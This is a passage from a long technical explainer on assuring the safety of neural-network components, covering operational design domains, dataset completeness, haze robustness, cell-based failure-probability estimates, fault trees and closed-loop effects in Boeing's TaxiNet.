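To derive the ODD of the vertical network, Werner and colleagues first dropped conditions that do not affect the network, such as latitude. They converted the rest into quantities that do, so absolute altitude became the difference in altitude between the two aircraft. If one climbs and the other descends, each at the maximum of 5,000 feet per minute, the difference can change by 10,000 feet within the network's 60-second look-ahead time, so the range runs from −10,000 to 10,000 feet. They then added GPS accuracy and, prompted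 by a diagram of the encounter, the pilot's reaction time. They found nothing further to add from an existing dataset.

The result has 16 attributes. The table for the horizontal network has 18, whereas an operational design domain (ODD) for the same task from MLEAP, an earlier European project, has six. The MLEAP ODD does not specify aircraft type, so it would admit data from helicopters, which move differently.

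The ODD sets both the GPS error and the pilot's reaction time to zero. Werner and colleagues took the reaction time from earlier research, and stating it at least lets readers criticize it. But any guarantee for this ODD applies only to a pilot who reacts instantly.

The format also has a column for the distribution of each attribute, which EASA requires. That column could supply the frequencies missing from the braking car's ODD, but for the vertical network, seven of its 16 entries read "constant" and the other nine are blank. Werner and colleagues say that developers can complete it only after collecting the data. The completed column will describe the assumed distribution P, but it will not show whether pilots meet other aircraft with the same frequencies.

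The format also lacks conditional ranges, which both ISO and EASA provide for, so it can state only an attribute's overall range, even where airspace rules would narrow it. Werner and colleagues count eight of the 11 EASA requirements they considered as fully met and the other three as partly met.

### Checking data against the domain

EASA asks that a dataset be complete, meaning that it covers the machine-learning ODD, and representative, meaning that its points are drawn independently and occur with the right frequencies.

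One way to check completeness is to divide the range of each parameter into steps, which cuts the domain into small boxes, and to count the data points in each box. For the braking car, suppose the makers distinguish two road types, three kinds of light, three levels of rain, three bands of visibility, four bands of speed, two ages of pedestrian and three kinds of movement:

2 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 4 × 2 × 3 = 1,296 boxes

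The conditional rule excludes the two faster speed bands in the poorest visibility, which removes a sixth of the boxes and leaves 1,080. With 100 images in each, the makers need 108,000 images, which is a lot of work but possible. If they add brightness, contrast and blur from the camera, at five levels each, the number of boxes is multiplied by 125. That makes 135,000 boxes and 13.5 million images. One further attribute with five levels raises the number of images to 67.5 million. The boxes are still coarse, since each covers every street and every coat.

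The makers could instead require only that each permitted pair of values appear together in at least one image. The first seven attributes have 168 such pairs, and one image covers 21 of them. But a failure that needs three conditions at once, such as a child at night in rain, could then go unnoticed. Someone also has to decide whether each empty box is a combination missing from the data or one that does not exist, like a runway at 15,000 feet.

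To check whether data are representative, EASA suggests standard statistical tests, such as the chi-square test, which compare a parameter's distribution in the data with the expected one. These tests work for parameters like time of day or average brightness, but they are not enough for whole images because, as EASA points out, nobody can list all possible backgrounds. They also require an expected distribution, and EASA lists getting reliable information about it among the main difficulties.

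Completeness and representativeness can conflict. A representative sample of 10,000 encounters contains about ten in fog. The network misses one pedestrian in 20 in fog, but it still has about a 60% chance of detecting all ten, so the makers could easily conclude that fog is harmless. A complete dataset would have far more encounters in fog, but its overall miss rate would no longer predict the rate on the road unless the makers weighted each condition by its frequency there.

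In *MLEAP*, a two-year project for EASA, Belkacem, Ioualalen and colleagues tried out methods for checking completeness and representativeness. They identified more than 15 factors that influence these properties and tested tools on tables, images and speech recordings. No tool could isolate even a few of the factors. The speech tests gave no useful results, and the other results were promising but still needed careful expert analysis. The final report dates from May 2024, so newer tools may do better, but even a better tool would assess data only against the parameters included in the ODD.

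### Does the network divide the world as people do?

In the 2024 University of York position paper *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, Ryan and McDermid argue that those parameters may be the wrong ones. A stated range of conditions, such as temperatures, works well for ordinary machines because engineers build parts for that range, a simple sensor can check it, and a human operator understands the limits much as the designers do. A neural network, however, receives arrays of numbers, and nothing in its training forces it to divide them into "day", "night" and "fog". A team could therefore fill all 1,080 boxes and become more confident in the network while still missing the inputs on which it fails.

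Ryan and McDermid give two examples. The object detector YOLOv5 labelled street art in a photograph of a building as a bus. In Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, an automated test car repeatedly changed its classification of a woman pushing a bicycle and lost track of her path before the fatal collision. The Tempe example is weaker support, because anybody can write "people pushing bicycles" into an ODD, so an ordinary omission from the design would also explain the failure. The street art is a better example, since few people would think of listing it. The fog formula that Ghalan and colleagues tried is stronger evidence, because its images closely resembled the simulator's fog but affected the network quite differently.

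As a remedy, Ryan and McDermid propose using the human description for the first design, then examining the trained network to find where it actually works. Engineers would analyse the gaps as safety problems, and retrain only where a gap is dangerous and no other safeguard would deal with it better. They would need to translate their findings back into real-world terms and repeat at least part of the work after each retraining. Ryan and McDermid are unsure how feasible this is and report no trial of it.

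### Haze, contrast and blur

Another response is to keep the human terms but to measure the network's behaviour along them. Paterson, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *DeepCert*, did this for haze, contrast and blur. To add haze, they mix every pixel x with a haze colour C:

x′ = (1 − ε)·x + ε·C

For haze, ε is the density, from 0 (the image is unchanged) to 1 (the image is a single flat colour). The contrast formula makes bright areas brighter and dark areas darker, and blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours. For each image, the tool searches for the smallest ε at which the network mislabels it.

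A hazy image can differ greatly from the original. With white haze at ε = 0.6, a black pixel moves by 153 of 255 brightness steps, whereas a typical perturbation ball allows two or eight. A verifier can still handle haze because only ε varies, so the hazy versions of one image form a line through the input space, which is a much smaller set than a ball.

Paterson and colleagues trained six networks on German speed-limit signs. On clear images, the best network labelled 98.8% correctly and the second-best 98.4%, but the second-best was more accurate above a haze density of about 0.7 and when contrast changed. Choosing by accuracy on clear images would therefore give the wrong network for a very hazy place. Results for individual signs can also mislead, as the 50 km/h sign seemed almost unaffected by haze only because both networks labelled a completely uniform image as "50 km/h".

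They also used a formal verifier to compare haze with the usual perturbation balls on two of the smaller networks. For one image, the first network lost the correct label at an L∞ radius of 0.002 (on a scale from 0 to 1) and the second at 0.006, so the second looked three times as robust. But the first withstood haze up to a density of 0.623, and the second only up to 0.525. For another image, the radii were equal, but the first network withstood twice as much haze. A certificate for a perturbation ball is therefore a poor guide to performance in haze, even for the same image.

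The verifier also found an error that testing missed. The tests look for the lowest haze density that causes a misclassification by repeatedly halving the range of possible densities. This is sure to find the lowest one only if the network, once it misclassifies an image, keeps doing so as the haze gets denser. Testing and proof agreed for all 30 sign images that Paterson and colleagues checked. But for one CIFAR-10 photograph of a truck, testing put the first failure at a density of 0.365, and the verifier found one at 0.0723. The network classified the truck as an automobile in light haze, correctly in somewhat denser haze, and as a bird at 0.365.

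Nobody would predict that sequence from a human understanding of haze, so the experiment supports Ryan and McDermid's argument as well as answering it. It shows that engineers can find surprising behaviour by varying a condition they have already named, but it gives them no way to discover others, such as street art. The haze is also simpler than real fog, because it is equally dense across the image, while real fog hides distant objects more than near ones.

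### Environments as programs

An engineer can also describe an environment as a probabilistic program, which is a program that makes random choices. Scenic is a language designed for this. The engineer writes down which objects a scene contains and how their positions and properties vary. Each run of the program produces one scene, and a simulator turns it into images.

For the braking car, the program might first choose day, night or fog with probabilities of 0.8, 0.199 and 0.001. It would then draw a speed permitted in that visibility and place a pedestrian at a random distance, in random clothes. Unlike the ODD table, this description contains frequencies and can express dependencies of any kind. It also ties the description to the network's inputs, because each image comes with the choices that produced it. If the network fails mostly on people in grey coats at dusk, the makers can see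 that in the record, even if no one suspected it. Tools such as ScenicProver use such programs in arguments about whole systems.

The frequencies are still assumptions, however precisely the program specifies them. The images come from a simulator, not the car's camera, and they include a painted bus only if someone has written one into the program.

Some researchers therefore take scenes from documents, to rely less on one engineer's imagination. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) describes two such tools. TARGET uses a language model to translate traffic rules into a small formal language, checks the translation, and generates scenes for a simulator. SAFE does something similar with accident reports, including sketches of the road. Accident reports can reveal conditions that the makers overlooked, but a report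 on a human driver's crash is unlikely to mention things that would confuse only a neural network, such as a painting that it mistakes for a bus.

### Machines whose users set the task

All these methods assume a fixed task. The makers of the braking car know that the network has to detect pedestrians, so they can ask which conditions make that hard. A robot controlled by a general-purpose model takes instructions from its user in ordinary language. If the user says "clear the table", the relevant conditions include what is on the table, such as plates, medicines or a burning candle. The next instruction may concern the garden, where different conditions matter. In the count of boxes, the instruction would be another attribute, but it has no finite list of values.

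Zheng and colleagues call such models "semantically open-ended" and advise drawing the boundary around a model's outputs rather than trying to prove the whole model correct. The model translates camera data into a structured description of objects, positions and relations, with a measure of uncertainty for each entry, and it must be able to answer "unknown". A written contract lists the assumptions behind the description, and these can include an ODD. Separate software uses the description to plan the robot's movements, and engineers can analyse this software with formal methods.

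This makes part of the problem finite, because engineers can list the types of object and the commands that may cross the boundary, and check how the planning software handles each. The model on the other side of the boundary can still receive any image or request. Zheng and colleagues accept that better perception alone cannot remove the resulting uncertainty. If the model enters the burning candle as a cup, the entry is still in a valid format, so the planner will put the candle in the cupboard.

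## How is robustness evidence turned into a failure probability?

To calculate the failure probability λ, the chance that the component errs on the next input, engineers weight the network's errors by how often the inputs that cause them occur:

λ = ∫ e(x) · p(x) dx

Here p(x) is the operational profile, written as a probability density over all inputs, and e(x) equals 1 if the network mislabels x and 0 if it does not. The integral adds up the probability of every input on which the network errs. For the braking car, with three conditions, it becomes a sum:

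| Condition | Share of encounters | Miss rate | Product | Share of all misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 0.8 | 0.0001 | 0.000080 | 24% |
| Night | 0.199 | 0.001 | 0.000199 | 60% |
| Fog | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.000050 | 15% |
| All | 1 | | λ = 0.000329 | |

The car misses about one pedestrian in 3,040. The plain average of the three miss rates is 0.017, or one in 59, which is 52 times the weighted rate because it counts fog as a third of all encounters. The makers can also use the weights to see where to improve the network. Most misses happen at night, even though the miss rate is 50 times as high in fog.

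The formula treats successive inputs as independent draws from the profile, but successive camera frames are not independent. Dong and colleagues therefore count only the frame in which an object first comes into view. Counting encounters instead of frames serves the same purpose for the braking car.

### From verified balls to a bound

*A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (Zhao, Banks and colleagues, 2020) gives a simple example of how robustness proofs can limit λ. The inputs are points on a line, and a verifier has proved that the network's label stays constant on an interval of fixed size around each tested point. If the network labels the tested points correctly and the true label is also constant within each interval, the network can err only outside the intervals. If every point on the line is equally likely to occur, λ is then at most the fraction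 of the line outside the intervals, which is 0.03 when they cover 97% of it. Because the verifier may have a bug and the true label may vary within an interval, Zhao and colleagues attach a degree of confidence to this bound.

This doesn't work for images. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers. If each ranges from 0 to 1, a ball of radius 0.1 covers at most one part in 10²¹⁴⁷ of the input space. Even 60,000 such balls leave practically all of the space uncovered, so the bound on λ is practically 1. Most of the uncovered space consists of images of random noise that no camera will record, so a useful method has to account for the operational profile.

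### The cell method

The reliability model of Dong and colleagues, a team that includes Zhao, does this by dividing the input space into small cells. If pᵢ is the probability that the next input falls into cell i, and λᵢ is the error rate within that cell, then

λ = Σ pᵢ · λᵢ

The running example comes from a student contest that Siemens held in 2021. Each input is a point in a unit square, and each point is red or green, like a traffic light. The organisers keep the colouring rule and the distribution of the points secret. Contestants receive a sample of labelled points, train a classifier, and have to justify an upper limit on the probability that it mislabels the next point.

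The calculation has four steps. Dong and colleagues first choose the cell size. Each cell should contain only one true label, so it has to be smaller than the distance between classes. The closest red and green points in the data are 0.004013 apart, so the cells have sides of 0.004, giving 250 × 250 = 62,500 cells.

They then estimate each pᵢ by kernel density estimation. This method places a smooth hump over every data point and averages the humps, so the result is high where points are dense. For n points x₁ to xₙ in d dimensions, the estimated density is

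p̂(x) = (1 / (n·hᵈ)) · Σ K((x − xⱼ) / h)

where K is the shape of the hump, here a Gaussian bell curve, and the bandwidth h sets its width. Multiplying the density at the centre of a cell by the cell's area, 0.000016, gives pᵢ. To see how uncertain pᵢ is, they resample the data many times, refit the density, and measure how much it varies.

In the third step, they draw random points from each cell, run the classifier on them, and take the share it mislabels as λᵢ. This requires the cell's true label. If the cell's data points all have the same label, they use that label. If the labels differ, they set λᵢ to 1 as a precaution. If the cell has no data points, they treat the label the classifier gives most often as the true one.

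Finally, they add up the products and combine the uncertainties. With E for an estimate and V for its variance,

V[λ] = Σ ( E[λᵢ]²·V[pᵢ] + E[pᵢ]²·V[λᵢ] + V[pᵢ]·V[λᵢ] )

and the upper limit at 97.5% confidence is E[λ] + 1.96·√V[λ].

Suppose the braking car's makers find 10 foggy encounters in a log of 10,000, and the network misses 50 of 1,000 pedestrians in test images taken in fog. Fog then contributes 0.00005 to λ, and the variance formula gives this contribution a standard deviation of about 0.000017. Uncertainty about the share of encounters that are foggy adds five times as much to the variance as uncertainty about the miss rate. A longer log would therefore make the estimate more precise, but more test images in fog would hardly help.

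### Seven assumptions

Dong and colleagues state seven assumptions, the last of which applies only to their version for images.

| | Assumption | Can it be tested? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A minimum distance separates the classes, and the data are sufficient to estimate it | Two close points with different labels would refute it, but no finite dataset can confirm it |
| 2 | The dataset follows the operational profile | Only by comparison with data from operation |
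| 3 | All points in a cell smaller than the minimum distance have the same true label | Partly, if people label points from a sample of cells |
| 4 | The classifier does better than random guessing in every cell | Partly, in the same way |
| 5 | All inputs within a cell are equally likely | Only with many real inputs per cell, which image datasets lack |
| 6 | The estimates of all pᵢ and λᵢ are independent | Yes, and it fails in the running example |
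| 7 | The choice of a limited number of cells causes most of the uncertainty | Yes, by calculating the uncertainties left out |

Siemens promised contestants only that the classes do not overlap, so a red and a green point may lie arbitrarily close together. A straight boundary between the colours that runs from one side of the square to the opposite side passes through at least 250 cells, or 0.4% of the total. Each of these cells contains two true labels, which violates the third assumption. Setting λᵢ to 1 as a precaution works only if points of both colours happen to lie in the cell.

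The second assumption often fails too. Dong and colleagues point out that developers usually collect balanced training data so that the network learns rare classes as well as common ones. They suggest correcting the dataset with weights or synthetic data, guided by experts or by records from similar products. This requires no image labelling, but the correction is only as reliable as those experts and records.

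Dong and colleagues concede that the sixth assumption is hard to justify and say they adopt it to keep the mathematics manageable. In the running example the bandwidth is 0.2, or 50 cell widths, so the same data points give neighbouring cells almost the same density. If one pᵢ is too high, so are its neighbours. The variance formula leaves this out, so the calculated uncertainty is too small.

### Why the test errors exceed the bounds

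Dong and colleagues applied the method to the running example and to two other synthetic datasets, one sparse and one dense.

| Dataset | Test error | Estimated λ | Published upper bound | Bound recalculated from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 0.0180 | 0.00489 | 0.00490 | 0.0088 |
| Sparse | 0.0800 | 0.00829 | 0.00832 | 0.0156 |
| Dense | 0.0079 | 0.00525 | 0.00525 | 0.0080 |

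All three test errors are above the published bounds. In the running example, the test error is nearly four times the bound.

Part of the problem appears to be a calculation error. The published bounds equal the estimate plus 1.96 times the published variance, but the formula uses the square root of the variance. The last column gives the bounds recalculated from the published variances using this formula. If the paper's variance column contains standard deviations, the published bounds are right. Otherwise, the correct bound for the dense dataset roughly equals its test error, but the other two test errors are still far above their bounds.

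Dong and colleagues explain that the classifiers are very robust and that the estimate mostly reflects robustness. This does not resolve the conflict, because if the test points follow the operational profile, the test error is itself an estimate of λ, made without cells, and the two figures should agree except for chance. A small test set could explain some of the difference, but chance could just as easily have made the test error too low.

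The vote in empty cells is a more likely cause. Suppose an empty cell has one true label and the classifier mislabels a fraction q of the cell. The vote gives the true label if q is below one half, and the estimated error rate is then q. If q is above one half, the vote gives the wrong label and the estimate is 1 − q, which is too low and falls to zero when the classifier is wrong everywhere in the cell. Apart from sampling noise, the vote can therefore make λᵢ too low but not too high.

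For example, suppose the true boundary between red and green is a vertical line, and the classifier places it 0.02 too far to the right. With evenly spread points, the classifier mislabels 2% of them, all in a strip five cells wide. If the cells in that strip are empty, the method finds errors only in the column that the classifier's boundary passes through. The estimate is then at most 0.2%, a tenth of the true rate.

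Most of the 62,500 cells must be empty unless the dataset is very large. Even with 10,000 points, at least 52,500 would be empty. The fourth assumption rules out cells in which the classifier is mostly wrong, but the calculation is meant to find out how often it is wrong. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that this is a strong assumption if there are "failure regions", and suggest looking for such regions or paying people to label points in them. The creator of a synthetic dataset knows every point's true label, and so could directly count the errors that the vote hides.

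Results from cells with data may also make the classifier look more reliable than it is. The labelled points in the running example are the training set, so the tests use inputs close to those the classifier was trained on. Its error on the training set is only 0.0005.

The weights probably explain less. Without them, the average error rate per cell is 0.0030. Weighting alone could raise it to 0.0180 only if the points were six times as dense in the cells with errors as in the average cell.

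The method also ignores uncertainty in cells where the classifier makes no errors on the sampled points, because it sets both the error rate and its variance to zero there. Mu and Lim (2024), in *Towards Precise Observations of Neural Model Robustness in Classification*, warn that approximate methods can overlook adversarial examples and overestimate robustness, and they use an exact binomial test instead. With no errors in 1,000 samples, the exact upper bound on the error rate is 0.0037 at 97.5% confidence. Omitting this uncertainty from a sum over tens of thousands of cells can make the sum's upper bound much too low.

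### The version for images

The input space for images has far too many cells to examine, so Dong and colleagues estimate the density in a compressed feature space. They train a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks in which an encoder reduces each image to a few numbers and a decoder reconstructs an image from them. They use eight numbers for MNIST's handwritten digits and 16 for CIFAR-10. They fit the kernel density to these lists of numbers, decode each list into a "clean" image, and put a perturbation ball around that image in the original pixel space. The radius is 0.3 for MNIST and 0.1 for CIFAR-10, just under their estimates of 0.369 and 0.106 for the class separation r. Since r is half the smallest distance between classes, the balls around images of different classes do not overlap.

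Errors within a ball can be so rare that simple random sampling may never find one. Dong and colleagues use multilevel splitting, which expresses a small probability as a product of larger ones, just as a one-in-a-million chance is the product of six one-in-ten chances. For one MNIST image, they estimated the probability of an error in the ball at about 6 × 10⁻¹⁹, although a formal verifier could not prove that the ball contained no errors. Such an estimate can be useful when a proof fails, but nobody could check a probability this small by ordinary testing.

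They then draw k balls at random and calculate the weighted average Σ wᵢλᵢ / Σ wᵢ, where the weight wᵢ is the estimated density. The table compares networks trained normally with networks trained on images altered by attacks (adversarial training).

| Network | Test error | Estimated λ |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, normal training | 0.0235 | 0.000474 |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 0.0212 | 0.000177 |
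| CIFAR-10, normal training | 0.0854 | 0.3152 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 0.1628 | 0.0968 |

For the first MNIST network, the estimate is 50 times lower than the test error, and the density weighting is one likely reason. If the dataset follows the operational profile, common kinds of image already appear more often among the balls, so weighting the balls by density counts that frequency twice.

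The same mistake would make the braking car look safer than it is. A representative sample of 10,000 encounters contains 8,000 by day, 1,990 at night and 10 in fog. The plain average of their miss rates is the correct 0.000329. Also weighting each encounter by its condition's share gives 0.000153, less than half the true value. For the image networks, the unweighted average over the balls is therefore the better estimate of λ. Dong and colleagues report that this average is higher than the test error for both normally trained networks.

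Two other features favour the MNIST network. Its estimate uses 70,000 balls, as many as there are images in the collection, and the network was trained on 60,000 of those images. The decoded images may also be easier to recognise than the originals if the autoencoder smooths away unusual strokes.

Dong and colleagues added the weighted average when they extended the method from an earlier paper, *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (2021). The first MNIST network has a test error of 0.0235 and an estimated λ of 0.000474, so an engineer who needs to show that λ is below 0.01 would reach opposite conclusions from the two figures.

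The CIFAR-10 estimates depend heavily on the fifth assumption, that all inputs within a ball are equally likely. A random image from a ball of radius 0.1 is a photograph with every pixel value randomly shifted by up to 25 of 255 brightness steps, so it looks grainy. The normally trained network makes about half as many errors as the adversarially trained one on unaltered photographs, but it does badly on grainy ones, so its estimated λ is more than three times as high. Which network is more reliable depends on how grainy the images in operation are. Dong and colleagues accept that real variation, such as changes in lighting, may follow a different distribution, and say that a safety case would have to justify the one it assumes.

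### Robots and a medical tool

Dong and colleagues also tried the method on a simulated underwater robot. Its detector had to recognise six objects, including a pipe, an oil barrel and the robot's docking cage. They compressed each 256 × 256-pixel image to eight numbers and removed images that showed more than one kind of object. Adversarial training lowered the estimated λ. It also lowered the detector's mean average precision, a standard score for detectors, from 0.92 to 0.85 on test images.

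On a real wheeled robot that had to recognise five traffic signs, adversarial training instead reduced the detector's score from 0.99 to 0.80, and for one-way signs from 0.99 to 0.52. Dong and colleagues concluded that the loss of accuracy can outweigh the gain in robustness and make the detector less reliable. They summarise the relationship as reliability = generalisability × robustness, where generalisability is how well the network handles new inputs. This is a rule of thumb, since they calculate λ from a weighted sum rather than by multiplying two scores.

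The method's estimate agreed with one from direct sampling, using 100,000 random samples, on CORONET, a tool that helps doctors decide whether to admit cancer patients with COVID-19. CORONET is a decision tree with only 11 inputs. The agreement supports the method's arithmetic for a small model, but it does not show that the random inputs resemble real patients.

Dong and colleagues list several problems they have not solved: learning the profile from sparse data, finding the true label of new inputs, knowing how inputs vary within a small region, finding rare errors efficiently, and choosing a fair sample of regions. Their work covers only classification. A detector must also locate objects, find them in time and track them, and the chance of failing at each task would need its own estimate. These estimates would then enter a fault tree, a diagram of how component failures combine into a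 system failure.

### Testing in proportion to use

If images from operation are available, engineers can estimate λ without balls or cells by having people label a random sample and counting the network's errors. For a reliable network this takes a lot of labelling. With λ = 0.000329, a sample of 10,000 encounters contains about three misses, and the standard error is 0.00018, more than half of λ.

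Engineers can reduce the labelling by looking where errors are likely and then correcting for having done so. Suppose the network reports low confidence in 1% of encounters, and 90% of the misses are among them. The makers label 5,000 encounters from this group and 5,000 from the rest, then calculate

λ = 0.01 × (miss rate in the low-confidence group) + 0.99 × (miss rate in the rest)

The standard error falls to about 0.00008 with the same amount of labelling. If low confidence predicts errors poorly, the estimate is less precise but still unbiased. Dong and colleagues cite a 2021 method by Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo that uses such clues, and *DeepSample* (2024) also uses sampling to estimate accuracy in operation. These methods do not test the network on small changes to each image. This omission does not matter if the operational data already contain the relevant disturbances, but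 it is serious if an attacker might add new ones.

Research on errors within a ball has continued separately. The guide *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (2025) draws on work that estimates how often a network errs under changes other than pixel noise, and on training methods that balance average against worst-case performance. These error estimates could replace the λᵢ in the cell method, but they would not improve the weights pᵢ.

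*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) also splits λ by type of error, treating the probability of failure per classification as the sum of a false-positive and a false-negative probability. For the braking car, a false positive means braking when no pedestrian is there, and a false negative means missing a pedestrian. The λ of 0.000329 covers only false negatives, so a network that reported a pedestrian in every image would have a λ of zero.

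The choice of weights matters for language models too. HIP-LLM, the method in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025), combines results on separate tasks according to an operational profile. In *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading-comprehension questions and 55.2% on another. A user who asked four questions of the first kind for every one of the second would get 83.8% correct answers, while the opposite mix would give 62.3%. The profiles in the HIP-LLM evaluation were illustrative, not measured. Measuring one would be difficult because it would have to cover combinations of intent, language, expertise and document type, and because privacy limits and selective feedback leave gaps in the records.

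### Can anyone estimate the density of images?

Dong and colleagues' first listed problem is learning the profile from sparse data, which is also the strongest objection to their version for images. For a smooth density in d dimensions, the mean squared error of a well-tuned kernel estimate shrinks in proportion to n^(−4/(d+4)), where n is the number of data points. Halving the root mean squared error therefore takes 8 times as much data in two dimensions, 64 times in eight, and 1,024 times in 16. In the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 photograph, it would take about 10⁴⁶³ times as much.

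Compression makes the calculation possible, but the resulting density describes the compressed images rather than the originals. Dong and colleagues observe that their reconstructed underwater images keep the essential features of the objects and blur the less important background, but that background may be just as important to the network. The street art that a detector labelled as a bus, for example, was part of a building. An encoder that drops such details would give the building the same density with or without the painting, so the estimated profile would contain no information about how often the network receives inputs of this kind.

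The objection applies to the density estimate, not to λ. Engineers can estimate λ without estimating densities by averaging over a representative sample of labelled images. If the available images are not representative, they can still weight a few named conditions, as in the braking example, because counting foggy encounters is far easier than estimating the density of a foggy image. They then have to assume that, within each condition, the test images resemble the ones the car will meet.

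## How does that probability become a claim about the whole system?

The braking car's network misses about one pedestrian in 3,040. Whether that is safe enough depends on how often pedestrians are in the car's path, what the rest of the car does after a miss, and how much risk people will accept. Engineers first derive a target for the network from a tolerable risk for the whole system. They then use their estimate of λ to calculate the rate at which the system creates a hazard.

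### From a tolerable risk to a target

Dong and colleagues follow this route for their simulated underwater vehicle, which inspects equipment such as pipelines and power cables. They begin with what the people involved want from a mission, which is for the vehicle to recognise every object due for inspection, hit nothing, keep a minimum distance from the equipment and dock safely. They then search for hazards with a HAZOP. For the data passed from the object detector to the path planner, its guide words include "too late", "no value" and "wrong value". A misclassification produces a wrong value, which can lead to erratic navigation, an unsafe distance, a collision or a failed inspection. The HAZOP also lists countermeasures, such as acoustic guidance and a rule that the vehicle stays well clear of anything it cannot identify confidently.

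One deviation can have several causes and several consequences, so engineers can't convert a HAZOP table directly into a fault tree. Dong and colleagues first write out chains of events, each leading from one cause through the vehicle's software to one consequence. They then join the chains with logic gates. The event above an OR gate happens if any of the events below it happens, while the event above an AND gate requires all of them. Engineers who know the probabilities of the events at the bottom of the tree can calculate the probability of the event at the top. They can also start with a limit for the top event and try different ways of dividing it among the components until they find one that the components can meet. If a network exceeds its share, the engineers have to retrain it or improve another part instead.

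Someone still has to choose the limit at the top of the fault tree. Dong and colleagues suggest comparing the vehicle with the human divers and remote operators who do such work now, much as civil aviation based its targets on past accident rates. But they warn that records of their performance may be lacking, and urge the industry to collect them. They set no numerical limit for the vehicle, so the fault tree gives no target for its detector.

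For the braking car, suppose the makers accept one failure to brake for a pedestrian per million hours of driving, and the car has one encounter per 100 hours. To meet that target, it must fail in at most 1 in 10,000 encounters, or 0.0001. An OR gate joins a miss by the network and a fault in the control software or brakes, because either can cause a failure. The makers allot 0.00001 to the software and brakes, which leaves 0.00009 for the network. Adding the network's estimated λ of 0.000329 to the 0.00001 gives 0.000339 failures per encounter, or one per 295,000 hours, which is more than three times the tolerable rate.

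### Which errors count

This calculation treats every miss as a hazard and every detection as safe, but neither assumption is quite right. A miss does no harm if the driver brakes in time. Dong and colleagues therefore say that only safety-related errors should count towards the estimate. For the underwater vehicle, confusing a gas tank with a gas canister may not matter if the planner keeps the same distance from both.

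A detection can also be dangerous. Object detectors draw a box around each pedestrian, and developers usually score the box by dividing the area it shares with the correct box by the total area the two cover. Cheng, Schuster and Burton (2021), in *Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures*, show that a box with a higher score can be less safe. A slightly small box scores well but leaves part of the pedestrian outside, where a planner without a safety margin may steer the car. A box that is much too large scores badly but can be safer, because a car that stays out of it cannot hit the person inside. They therefore call a detection safe if the predicted box contains the whole correct box. To achieve this, they enlarge every box by the largest factors that any training image required, which in their example are 1.9 for width and 1.2 for height. Enlargement does not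 help when the network draws no box, and it may make the car brake for empty road.

Cheng and colleagues then used a theorem prover to check the argument that the enlarged boxes cover pedestrians throughout the ODD. Their first two premises were that the enlarged boxes cover every labelled box in the training data and that the training data faithfully represent the ODD. The proof failed until they added a basic rule about one area covering another and the premise that the labelled boxes cover the actual pedestrians. A common method for combining confidence in evidence would have given 100% confidence in the conclusion from the first two premises alone.

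The premise about the ODD is much harder to satisfy than the premises Cheng and colleagues had to add. In their formal version, anything true of all the training images must also be true of every image in the ODD. "Belongs to the training data" is true of all the training images, so taken literally, the condition can hold only if the car never meets a new image. Cheng and colleagues call the condition extremely strong and say they chose it for simplicity.

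### A backup sensor that fails in the same fog

The makers of the braking car could meet their target by adding a second sensor and braking whenever either sensor reports a pedestrian. The car then misses a pedestrian only if both sensors do (an AND gate). Suppose the second sensor misses 1% of encounters by day, 1% at night and 50% in fog.

| Condition | Share of encounters | Network misses | Backup misses | Both miss, as a share of all encounters |
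|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 0.8 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.0000008 |
| Night | 0.199 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.0000020 |
| Fog | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.0000250 |
| All | 1 | 0.000329 | 0.01049 | 0.0000278 |

The probability that both sensors miss is about 0.000028. This is eight times the 0.0000035 an engineer would get by multiplying the two overall miss rates, because fog makes both sensors worse at once. Only one encounter in 1,000 happens in fog, but fog accounts for 90% of the cases in which both sensors miss. With the allowance for software and brakes, the car now fails about once in 2.6 million hours, which is within the limit. Multiplying the overall miss rates would have given once in 7.4 million hours.

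Even the correct figure assumes that the two sensors fail independently within each condition. At night, both might miss the same people in dark clothes. In the worst case, the backup misses everybody the network misses, and the joint miss rate is 0.000329 again, the same as without the backup. To rule this out, the makers have to test both sensors on the same encounters rather than separately. For an OR gate, by contrast, the sum of the probabilities is an upper limit however closely the causes are related.

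Successive camera frames also act as backups, because a network that misses a pedestrian in one frame may detect them in the next. The earlier example of the stopped vehicle covered only the two extremes, independent misses and completely dependent ones. For a case in between, suppose the network misses 1% of frames, and after each miss it misses the next frame with probability r. The chance that it misses 14 given frames in a row is then 0.01 · r¹³, which is about one in a million for r = 0.5 and 1 in 400 for r = 0.9. The miss rate per frame is 1% in both cases, so engineers cannot turn it into a hazard rate without data on how long runs of misses last.

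### Steering errors change the next image

Fault trees also leave out the feedback between a system and its surroundings. Researchers have studied this feedback most closely in TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing network that helps an aircraft follow the centreline of a runway or taxiway. From the images of a camera on the right wing, TaxiNet estimates how far the aircraft is from the centreline and how far its heading is off. A controller uses these estimates to steer. One published version sets the steering angle to

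φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ

where p is the estimated distance from the centreline and θ the estimated heading error. Suppose the network always places the aircraft 1 m further right than it is. The controller then steers left until the estimated distance is zero, at which point the aircraft is 1 m left of the centreline. From then on, all the camera's images come from there.

Those images may be harder for the network. In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) tested TaxiNet on 11,108 images from Boeing and sorted its position estimates into five bands.

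| True position | Images | Correct band |
|---|---|---|
| Far left | 398 | 25% |
| Left | 2,693 | 37% |
| Centre | 4,084 | 84% |
| Right | 3,304 | 66% |
| Far right | 629 | 36% |

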